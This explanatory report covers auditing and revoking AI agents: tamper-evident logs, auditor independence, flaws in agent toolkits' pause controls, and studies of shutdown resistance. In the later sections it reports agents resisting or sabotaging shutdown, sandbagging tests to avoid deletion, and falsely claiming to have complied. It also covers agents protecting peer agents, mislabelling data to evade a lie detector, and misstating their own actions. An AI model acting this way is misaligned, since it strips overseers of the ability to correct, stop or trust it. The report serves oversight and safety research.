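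The following measurements bear only indirectly on auditability. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Of the 617, 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These are security flaws, not gaps in auditability, but logs from software with such flaws are weaker evidence. A checkpoint called Aegis, which inspects each tool call and writes a signed record of it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis recorded which agent made each call but only part of the delegation chain behind the call.

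Nian and colleagues also embedded a statistical pattern in agents' text so that an auditor could tell which agent wrote what without logs. When they stripped out every agent identifier, the method named the right agent less than a quarter of the time, so it is far too unreliable to justify removing an agent. All three tools come from the same group of researchers, who have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

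### How a log can reveal tampering

A *digital signature* shows who wrote an entry. The writer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes the entry, the check fails. But whoever controls the storage can delete a signed entry, and the signatures on the other entries will still be valid.

A *hash chain* makes such deletions visible. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes even slightly. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the company that keeps the log deletes the second of four entries, the third still contains the deleted entry's fingerprint. The company could hide the deletion by recalculating and re-signing every later entry, or it could remove entries from the end instead. An outsider can detect either change only if they already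 have a fingerprint from the original chain.

To check one entry against that stored fingerprint, the outsider has to work through every entry in between. A *Merkle tree* shortens the check by repeatedly joining fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, the top hash (usually called the root hash). Real systems use very long fingerprints, but this example uses two-digit numbers. To join two of them, a toy rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits.

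| Item | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: overseer authorises A | | 17 |
| Entry 2: A delegates to C | | 42 |
| Entry 3: C delegates to D | | 63 |
| Entry 4: D writes the order | | 88 |
| Entries 1 and 2 joined | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| Entries 3 and 4 joined | 3 × 63 + 7 × 88 = 805 | 05 |
| Top hash | 3 × 45 + 7 × 5 = 170 | 70 |

Suppose the auditor already holds the top hash, 70, and the company produces entry 3. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company also supplies the numbers 88 and 45. The auditor calculates the entry's fingerprint, 63, joins it with 88 to get 05, then joins 45 with 05 to get 70, the same as the top hash. If the company had altered the entry so that its fingerprint became 64, the auditor would get 08 and then 91. The toy rule would be easy to cheat, but designers of real hash functions aim to make cheating infeasible. In a log of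 a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other entry.

The company could still keep two logs, each with valid proofs, and show one to the overseer and the other to D's owner. This is called equivocation, and VERA cannot prevent it. The defence is to use *witnesses*, outside parties that receive each new top hash, check that the log has only grown since the last one, and sign the hash. The overseer and D's owner accept a top hash only if enough witnesses have signed it. Two different signed hashes for a log of the same length prove that the company has cheated.

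One dishonest witness can defeat a rule that requires two signatures out of three, but not one that requires three out of four, by the same arithmetic as for voting members who may lie. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard published in June, sets out a general design for public logs of signed statements.

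| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed entries | Changes by anyone without the writer's key | Deleted entries |
| Hash chain with a fingerprint held outside | Changes, deletions and reordering before that fingerprint | Two versions of the log |
| Merkle tree with a top hash held outside | The same, with a short proof for each entry | Two versions of the log |
| Enough honest witnesses | Two versions of the log | Events nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start |

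### Unaltered is not the same as complete or true

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. It contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't decide whether the fourth email broke the rule without more evidence.

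For another email, the agent's chat window logged that a user had clicked to confirm. But the rule required a grant from the firm's authorisation server, and the server's complete log had no grant for that email. This one email disproves the firm's claim, even if other records are missing.

It is much harder to confirm that an agent sent no forbidden emails than to disprove it. If the auditor has only the agent's own log, and every email in it complied with the rules, the agent could still have sent a forbidden email and left it out. The log would be the same either way, so no reliable method could confirm the claim from that log alone. The auditor needs evidence from a source that would have recorded the missing email.

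In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. They gave one harness a hash chain, then made it falsify its own log in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in half the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification all 28 times. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

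Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked language models and people to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. A panel of people caught 37%, with a 10% false alarm rate.

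*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a subtler error, in which a valid fingerprint covers only part of a file because the software stopped reading at a size limit. It recommends attaching a statement of scope to each important record: whether the observation finished, what it was meant to include and what it left out.

### Why the agent's account is not enough

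Asking an agent what it did is easy, but its answer can be wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of agent failures and counts 679, or 10.3%, in which the agent misstated its own actions. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files when it had updated 14. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. These figures show how common misreporting is among recorded failures, but they don't measure how often an agent's report is false.

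Even an accurate self-report leaves out most of the detail. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents' self-reports mentioned about one action in eleven. An agent revoked halfway through a task may never write a final report, which supports the guidance described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) to record each event as it happens.

The remedy is a second recorder outside the agent's control. Dai and colleagues ran agents in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of the traffic between harness and model. They compared this ledger with the harness's log, treating entries missing from the log as omissions and entries found only in the log as fabrications. On runs with a model they had not used to develop the method, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

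*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, not yet built, that would place recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if someone later removes entry 57, the jump from 56 to 58 reveals the loss. The recorder must assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own actions could hide an action by not numbering it.

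A service's fence is a natural place for such a recorder because every action must already pass through it. An audit can therefore be complete only under complete mediation, the same condition that makes a fence effective. If D can pay a supplier through a service that nobody monitors, the missing payment will leave no gap in the record numbers. A record made at the point of action also won't show why D acted.

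### The IETF draft on auditing agents

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common way to audit agents across companies. Users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction. A separate auditing service signs the records, stores them and registers them in a public log. It may also attach *attestation*, which is evidence about what software was running when the record was created. The auditor compares the records with the user's instructions and the authority in force at the time, without having to trust the agent.

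A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, what that authority covers and any limits on it, such as an expiry time. An identifier shared across the task links the record to the user's request and to later actions. Nobody may remove or reorder earlier parties in the delegation chain. Separate records track each change in authority, including revocation, so the auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

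In the running example, an auditor with every delegation record could rebuild the graph that VERA needs. The sample action record in the draft contains only one chain, such as overseer to A to C to D. An auditor could use that chain to identify whose job D was doing, but not to decide whether D should keep its authority, because the chain leaves out B's delegation to C.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles. They also leave real-time enforcement out of scope. The draft allows an agent's host to record the agent's actions, which is simpler but lets the host and agent collude. In that case, it calls for an independent recorder or registration in a public log.

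The draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, so it has no official standing. It first appeared in May 2026 as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The current version dates from 7 September and expires on 11 March 2027. The field names in its examples are placeholders. Kühlewind also proposed forming a working group, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on 6 July.

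Until there is a standard, somebody has to combine the records from different companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives this job to whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents. In the example, that is the company running A and B, which may be under investigation, so the overseer should receive its own copy of the records directly from the services.

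### When the auditor is the weak point

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the audited agent, and who could have falsified the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by an AI agent running on the same model as the agent it audits therefore scores zero, even if a regulator pays for it and the logs are well protected.

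On the first scale, an agent or team reviewing itself scores 0, another team under the same management scores 1, and an outside firm paid by the audited company scores 2. For a score of 3, someone other than the audited company must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have an enforceable right of access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed AI system audits and found that most had no external, independent auditor. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so this partly reflects how new the field is.

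*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors' pay never depend on their findings, and that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. An overseer could charge every company in the group a fee and assign auditors from a shared pool. But an auditor who depends on the overseer for work may be reluctant to find that the overseer was wrong about A. If A and the overseer are in a dispute, neither should choose the auditor alone.

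Access can matter as much as payment. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another individual IETF draft, lets the operator grant outside auditors access for a limited time and purpose. An operator with something to hide could make that access very narrow. Unless the law gives the auditor a right of access, the overseer should make access a condition of joining the group. That access should cover the original records from outside services and the full list of grants, since an auditor who gets only a summary can't repeat the operator's checks.

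Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering to show why an auditor should not share the agent's model. Let γ be the probability that a shared weakness makes every auditor miss a fault, and *q* the probability that each one misses it for its own reasons. The probability that all *k* auditors miss it is

γ + (1 − γ) × *q*^*k*.

With γ = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, one auditor misses 44% of faults, three miss about 31%, and adding more never brings the rate below 30%. Two auditors whose errors are unrelated would together miss only 19%, even if each still missed 44% alone.

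In practice, errors are usually related, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Switching to another company's model may therefore help much less than the formula implies. Having a person or an ordinary program repeat the most important checks is a better safeguard, though people also struggle to spot the hard faults.

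Anyone who disagrees with an audit must be able to challenge it. The auditor should publish its error rate, if it has one, and give A's owner the evidence behind each finding so that a second auditor can check it. Recording the original finding in a public log would stop the first auditor from quietly changing it. "Undecidable" must also be an acceptable verdict, or auditors will feel pressure to guess.

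### Privacy and confidentiality

The records that make an audit possible can expose customers' messages, trade secrets and agents' reasoning. Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn that the identifiers linking records across services reveal who took part in a task and how large it was. Even without reading any messages, D's owner could use these identifiers to learn which other suppliers A has hired.

Their solution is to register a fingerprint of each record and keep the content elsewhere, under tighter control. In a dispute, the owner hands the content to the auditor, who checks it against the fingerprint. The owner should add random data to a short message before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess likely messages such as "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches.

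Fingerprints take up little space, so the overseer can keep them for years after the content is deleted. But a fingerprint can't reveal what a deleted message contained. Privacy law may require deletion, and an owner could use this as an excuse to destroy evidence. A sensible compromise is to keep the content for a fixed period, pause deletion when an investigation opens, and record every deletion and the reason for it. Routine audits would then need only fingerprints and basic details such as time, sender and authority, and auditors would see the full content only in a specific case.

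### Enough evidence to suspend or remove an agent

Sardianos and colleagues link the strength of evidence to the claims it can support. An unverified account is only a source of hypotheses. A complete, unaltered record from one recorder supports a description of what happened. To claim that an agent caused some harm, the auditor must also replay events without the agent's action and see whether the harm still occurs. To name a responsible person or company, the evidence must agree with records from independent recorders in other organisations. They expect most investigations to get only as far as describing what happened.

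They don't apply these levels to standing, where the cost of a mistake also matters. Suppose suspending agent A for a week costs $2,000 in lost work if A is innocent and prevents $50,000 of harm if A is compromised. Suspension is worthwhile if the probability that A is compromised exceeds 2,000 ÷ 52,000, or about 4%. After the week, the overseer must reinstate or remove A. If replacing an innocent A would cost $30,000 and reinstating a compromised one would cost $50,000, removal is worthwhile if that probability exceeds 37.5%.

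On these figures, the overseer should sometimes remove an agent that is probably innocent. This is easier to justify because standing is a permission rather than a right, and because the overseer can preserve a removed agent and restore it later. Requiring strong evidence before removal would also reward agents that are good at hiding it.

The calculation leaves out how the standard of evidence affects other people's behaviour. If weak evidence were enough for permanent removal, a rival could get A expelled by stealing its credentials or planting a false entry. Companies might refuse to contribute agents to a group that could expel them and brand them as dangerous on mere suspicion. Attackers could also exploit easy suspension. If an attacker gets two honest members of a five-member group suspended, the remaining three are too few to withstand a single liar.

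A short suspension should probably require a low standard of proof, and permanent removal as a punishment a much higher one. An overseer who only wants to change suppliers doesn't have to prove misconduct.

| Decision | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|
| Suspend A for a fixed period | One authenticated record of a forbidden act under A's credentials, or an unexplained gap in records its owner had to keep |
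| Remove A permanently for misconduct | A record of the act from a service that neither A nor its accusers control; a complete list of grants with none covering the act; evidence that nobody else used A's credentials; and a chance for A's owner to reply |
| Hold A's owner responsible for harm | All of this, plus a replay showing that A's act made the difference and matching records from another organisation |
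| End A's standing for budget or business reasons | A valid order from the overseer |

If agent A's owner loses the records, the auditor can't conclude that A broke the rules. But reinstating A automatically would reward owners for losing evidence. The overseer can avoid this by making record-keeping a condition of standing. Failing to keep records would then be a breach in itself, and repeated failures could justify removing A even if the auditor never discovers what A did.

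Groups create a further difficulty, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. Suppose three interchangeable agents each try to leak the same file. Removing any one of them from the replay would not prevent the leak, so none appears to have caused it. They propose comparing the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

(effect of removing all − sum of individual effects) ÷ effect of removing all.

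Here the result is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which indicates that the agents caused the harm only in combination. If the three had worked in sequence and any one of them could have stopped the leak, the result would be (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. A high score is a reason to suspend all the agents during the investigation, but not to remove them all for misconduct. Companies often run duplicate agents for reliability, which produces the same pattern. Nobody has tested what score should count as suspicious.

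A suspension also needs a clear way to end. Sato's draft has separate signed records for suspending an agent, starting its recovery and restoring its authority, and blocks any new authorisation until the record restoring its authority is in place. If the component that enforces the rules was compromised, an outside service has to confirm that it is sound again, for the same reason that an agent may not certify its own successor.

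## Experiments on stop controls and on how models respond to removal

An overseer who suspends A during an investigation needs the pause control to stop A's actions and needs A not to work around it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately, in some experiments on the software that runs agents and others on the models' behaviour. The software experiments give clearer results.

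### What a pause leaves running

Khan tested the stop controls in six open-source toolkits for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The controls imply four guarantees:

1. While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never happens.
3. When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
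4. Once the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

None of the six kept every guarantee that applied to it. Khan infers these guarantees from the controls' names and documentation, as the vendors never formally promised all of them. For instance, LangGraph's documentation describes the ability to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which most readers would take to mean pausing the whole run.

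Khan's tests need no language model. They use small programs that differ only in the stop control and write an entry in a log instead of taking each real action. Khan decided beforehand which entries would count as a failure. The results therefore describe the toolkits, not any model's choices, and they were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

The most serious failure was that a request for approval stops only the branch of a job that made it, while other branches running at the same time can continue. This happened in all five toolkits that can ask for approval before an action (CrewAI only asks for a review afterwards). Suppose C is closing an old account in one branch and paying a supplier in another. If the first branch stops to ask the overseer for approval, the payment can go out before the overseer answers, and rejecting the request won't reverse it.

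Reacting faster wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the toolkit returns control to anyone who could answer. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 that were due in a later step or depended on the approval did. Developers can avoid the problem in LangGraph by never putting a consequential action in the same step as an approval request.

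The other failures varied between toolkits. Both versions of LangGraph repeat work done just before an approval request, because they restart the interrupted step from the beginning. Three other toolkits save finished work and don't repeat it. In all five Python toolkits, an action running on a separate worker thread could still take effect after the caller saw the run cancelled. The OpenAI toolkit doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but doesn't mislead them.

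### How often the gap opens

A fault in a toolkit does harm only when a model requests a risky action at the wrong moment. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave each 300 runs across three tasks chosen as likely to trigger the fault. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The fault occurred every time a model requested the risky combination of actions, as expected from the earlier tests, so the live runs measure how often models plan their work this way.

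On ordinary work, models seldom request a harmless lookup and a consequential action in the same batch. Khan also recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, the combination that had caused the trouble in the live runs. However, GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions in the same batch 9 times out of 52, and pausing to approve one of them would not have held back the others.

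This caution depends on the task. Given tasks with two natural actions, such as deploying a program and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also trigger the fault. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, which produced the risky combination in 121 of 400 runs across four models. The refund went through during the pause in all 121. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a newer model running on the same toolkit would be exposed to the same fault.

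### A gate outside the toolkit

Khan's fix, SoundGate, runs as a separate program. A tool must send it a request before acting, and SoundGate then releases, holds or refuses the action. It holds anything that needs approval and records what people have rejected. It refuses to release the same action twice and refuses everything from a cancelled run. The toolkit's branches still run ahead of the pause, but they can only send requests.

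With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause, and the gate blocked every violation that Khan had measured in the six toolkits. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it also let through all 20 legitimate writes, adding about 1.1 milliseconds to each. Twenty conversations are too few to show that the gate never makes an agent less successful, but such a short delay is unlikely to matter when each conversation takes over half a minute.

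The code that connects a tool to the gate takes about 20 lines. Finding every tool in a large system that needs this code is harder, and the gate works only if every action passes through it (complete mediation). Khan handles forgotten tools by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. An unconnected tool then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Actions that work through shared files or other programs on the same machine need separate restrictions. The gate also has to keep running, because every action that depends on it stops when it fails.

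SoundGate cancels whole runs and does not track delegation edges. To cut A off from C with it, the overseer would have to make C do A's and B's jobs in separate runs, each labelled with the planner that ordered it. The overseer could then cancel the runs for A without affecting those for B. D's company would need its own gate.

### Cutting off one client and sparing the rest

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) examines the speed and precision of revocation. The experiment put a gateway in front of a service that held invented records, and set up a decoy server that no legitimate client had reason to use. A test client playing the attacker held a valid key to the records. When it logged in to the decoy, an alert caused the gateway to revoke that client's access.

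The gateway refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, although the key was still valid. A legitimate client then completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway also rejected alerts that were forged or replayed. Without these checks, any member could get a rival expelled. The timing comes from a single run, and an earlier version of the gateway took up to 266 milliseconds. The test also made it easy to cut off only the attacker, since the two clients had separate identities and neither had delegated anything to the other.

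Ghifiardi then let groups of language-model agents attack the service. This time the bait was a fake key on a debugging page. In one test, the gateway revoked three attackers' access between 39 and 59 seconds after serving them the bait and refused their 58 later requests. Other agents kept their access.

In another test the gateway revoked a legitimate agent. The agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. The records were accurate, but the assumption that only an attacker would touch the bait was wrong. That assumption is less safe when the legitimate users are language models that try whatever looks useful. The gateway's revocations lasted only 15 minutes, which is sensible for evidence this weak.

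The traps did little to prevent theft beyond what removing the leaked key did. In a separate test of 60 sessions, an agent stole the records in all 20 sessions where the debugging page leaked a real key, and in none of the 20 where the page had been removed. There were also no thefts in the 20 sessions where bait replaced the page, and the gateway caught and revoked the attacker in 19 of them.

The models in these tests had 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and each group test ran only once. Some attackers failed only because they kept using the wrong address. Ghifiardi's gateway kept its list of revoked clients in memory, so a restart would presumably restore access for all of them.

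### Whether agents stop when someone tells them to

Agents that accept a stop order are less likely to mount a determined challenge to a fence, but there are theoretical reasons to expect that some won't accept one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents don't by cutting off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserting an order to stop, and asking a model to continue from there.

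These tests gave seven models six versions of the stop order at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). In each test, the agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check on whether the order carried the trusted operator's signature.

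Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the order was plain text that the agent couldn't check. In a third set, they hid a fake order in a file or query result that the agent read while working, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Didn't comply, developers' sessions | Didn't comply, Terminal-Bench | Didn't comply, Terminal-Bench with no signature check | Stopped for a fake order |
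|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns matter most for a group. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed real orders, but it obeyed most of the fake ones too. If C behaved like that, any member that could write to the project record could halt C by writing that a human had ordered an emergency stop. Claude Fable 5 almost never obeyed a fake order, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the real ones. When it could check signatures, that rate fell to zero on the same benchmark. An overseer therefore needs signed orders as much to protect agents from false removal as to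 make removal work.

In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had checked the order's signature and learned that the order was genuine. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason for not complying. Kimi treated a budget warning that included an explicit order to terminate as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." On SWE-bench, the rate of failures to comply rose from 0.3% near the start of a task to 1.2% near the end.

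Not all of these cases amount to defiance. The instructions listed postponing as an available action, so an agent might reasonably have thought it was allowed. In 18.5% of the failures in developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no delay but still selected "defer", which looks more like confusion about the options.

Low failure rates also add up in a group. If an overseer sends a stop order to 50 agents and each has a 1% chance of ignoring it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one carries on, assuming they fail independently. Agents that share a model probably don't fail independently. If they always failed together, the chance of any failure would be only 1%, but all 50 would ignore the order when it happened.

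### When the agent gets to make the decision

In a November study, *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It resisted in 64% of episodes, the highest rate of the 15 models they tested. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and the average over 6,944 episodes was 26.4%.

The contrast probably arises mainly because nobody gave the agent an order. In each of the 142 scenarios, a simulated person brings the agent a problem, and the agent's own tools show that the right solution involves its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. A hospital pharmacy agent, for example, has to report a fault in its own dose checks, even though the report will get it switched off. Zhang and colleagues also use a broad definition of resistance, which counts agents that protest and then comply. But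 in 70% of the cases they counted as resistance, the person never got the outcome they needed.

Agents resisted most often when deciding whether to give up access or computing power. They did so in 69% of episodes, and all 15 models resisted this type of decision at least some of the time. Decisions about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle for resistance. This counts against assuming that a narrow revocation will meet less resistance than switching an agent off. The 69% figure may depend on the particular scenarios, since some types of decision had as few as two.

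When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion in 12 of the scenarios with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its settings and data, the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate dropped from 10% of episodes to 3%, but cases in which it cited its task stayed at 12%. So a promise to preserve A may make A less protective of itself without making it more willing to leave a job unfinished. Telling the agent that the work would get done without it did reduce task-based resistance, by about half.

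When the step required the agent to do something, 82% of the agents that resisted blocked it, usually by agreeing and then never doing it, compared with fewer than half when the step would happen unless the agent interfered. The overseer should therefore carry out a revocation itself and not ask A to hand in its own credentials.

The conversation alone doesn't reliably show whether an agent has complied. In 35% of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the step and didn't, and in another 9% it falsely said it had taken the step. Tool logs exposed most of these cases, but not those in which the agent made the expected call but changed what it submitted. An agent asked to recommend whether it should be kept could file a biased report, and the log would show only that it had filed a report.

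### Protecting other agents

Much less evidence exists on whether agents protect one another, although this matters a great deal for removing a member from a group. Zhang and colleagues cite *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), in which Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that agents protected other agents they had been told to shut down. Zhang and colleagues' own study includes a few such scenarios. When agents resisted shutting down a related agent, they intervened directly in 70% of cases, for example by cancelling the shutdown, compared with 19% of resistance cases across all types of decision. These percentages don't show how often agents protect a peer, because they count only cases in which agents resisted.

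Each peer in these scenarios was closely tied to the agent, as its own sub-agent, another copy of the same model, or an agent with a say in whether the first agent stayed. The scenarios could describe A protecting a helper it had created, but not C protecting A because A sends C work.

Another of their tests suggests that agents favour themselves over their peers. In it, agents labelled transcripts as honest or deceptive to train a lie detector. They passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the labelling agent itself, but in only 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. The evidence is strong enough that an overseer shouldn't rely on C to switch off A, or on A to switch off its helpers.

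### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Much of the dispute concerns an earlier experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In more than 100,000 trials, they gave thirteen models a simple task and a mechanism that could shut them down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism. In the worst condition, sabotage occurred up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

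Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025 while that work was still in progress, gives a more ordinary explanation. Its researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it saw as its main task. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting. On this view, the experiment had given the model two conflicting instructions with no order of priority.

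That explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro well, but it doesn't account for all the results. Schlatter and colleagues found that stronger instructions reduced sabotage in most models without eliminating it. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, some agents kept working despite signed orders that left little doubt about what the operator wanted.

Zhang and colleagues varied who a decision would harm. Agents deliberately failed a test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when a high score had no effect, which is hard to explain without some tendency to protect themselves. But when a cost cut threatened one service, agents shielded it at least as often when it was an ordinary tool (64%) as when it was the agent itself (51%). A coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free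 clinic's notes.

Some of what Zhang and colleagues counted as resistance may have been good judgement. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate of resistance, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Many overseers would prefer that to an agent that decides its own future, but the study counted it as delay because the human had already delegated the choice.

The right remedy depends on why an agent resists removal. If its instructions conflict, the overseer can give revocation priority over every task and arrange for someone else to finish the work. These steps won't be enough for an agent whose training has given it a general tendency to keep its access.

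### Repairing a group after contamination

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to trace and redo work that depends on bad material. The software records each agent's state in every round and links it to the agent's next state and to the states of any agents that used its messages. A small model scores each response for signs of trouble. An inspector agent then starts from the most suspicious states and follows the links, deciding at each step whether to look further or stop.

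PropGuard next classifies each collected state as harmful or not. A harmful state with no harmful state before it counts as a source. PropGuard corrects the source, for instance by removing a malicious instruction, cleaning a memory entry or running a tool again. Every agent downstream then repeats its work in order. No agent has to leave the group, and work that didn't depend on the source stays unchanged.

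Yan and colleagues compared it with seven other defences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when agents worked in a chain, each passing its results to the next.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions, common-sense questions | 52.0% | 26.7% | 16.0% |
| Malicious instructions, general-knowledge questions | 40.7% | 15.3% | 12.3% |
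| Malicious instructions, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Corrupted tool results | 44.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

No single rival was best at everything, so PropGuard's lead over any one of them is larger than it looks in the table. In groups arranged as a tree, attacks still succeeded 5.7% to 18% of the time.

These are good results for repairing shared state, but they were obtained under favourable conditions. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks in which they knew exactly how the contamination had spread, which an overseer will seldom know. The method also requires access to every agent's messages, memory and tool results, which D's company may not want to share.

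Misaligned goals can also outlast the agent that held them, as Das, Tay and colleagues found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026).

### From the laboratory to a working group

Khan's findings are the easiest to apply outside the laboratory. A company that runs the same version of LangGraph and puts an approval request beside a payment should expect the payment to go through during the pause, whatever model it uses. An update could fix the fault, so the company needs to repeat the test with each new version.

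The behavioural rates don't carry over in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was about 1% in one study and 64% in another because the researchers asked different questions in different settings. An overseer who wants a figure for A has to test A's model on A's kind of work, with the orders the overseer would really send. Biyani and colleagues designed their method for this kind of testing, and it can turn any recording of an agent into a shutdown test. But the method only measures how an agent responds to an order that has arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score.

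Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 95% or higher for the two benchmarks and 79% for the developers' sessions, which is close to what the same judges gave real transcripts. Recognising a test doesn't always prevent resistance. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B noted in their reasoning that nearly every one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios was probably a test, but Kimi K3 still resisted in 29% of the episodes for which its reasoning was available, and Qwen3.8-27B in 48%.

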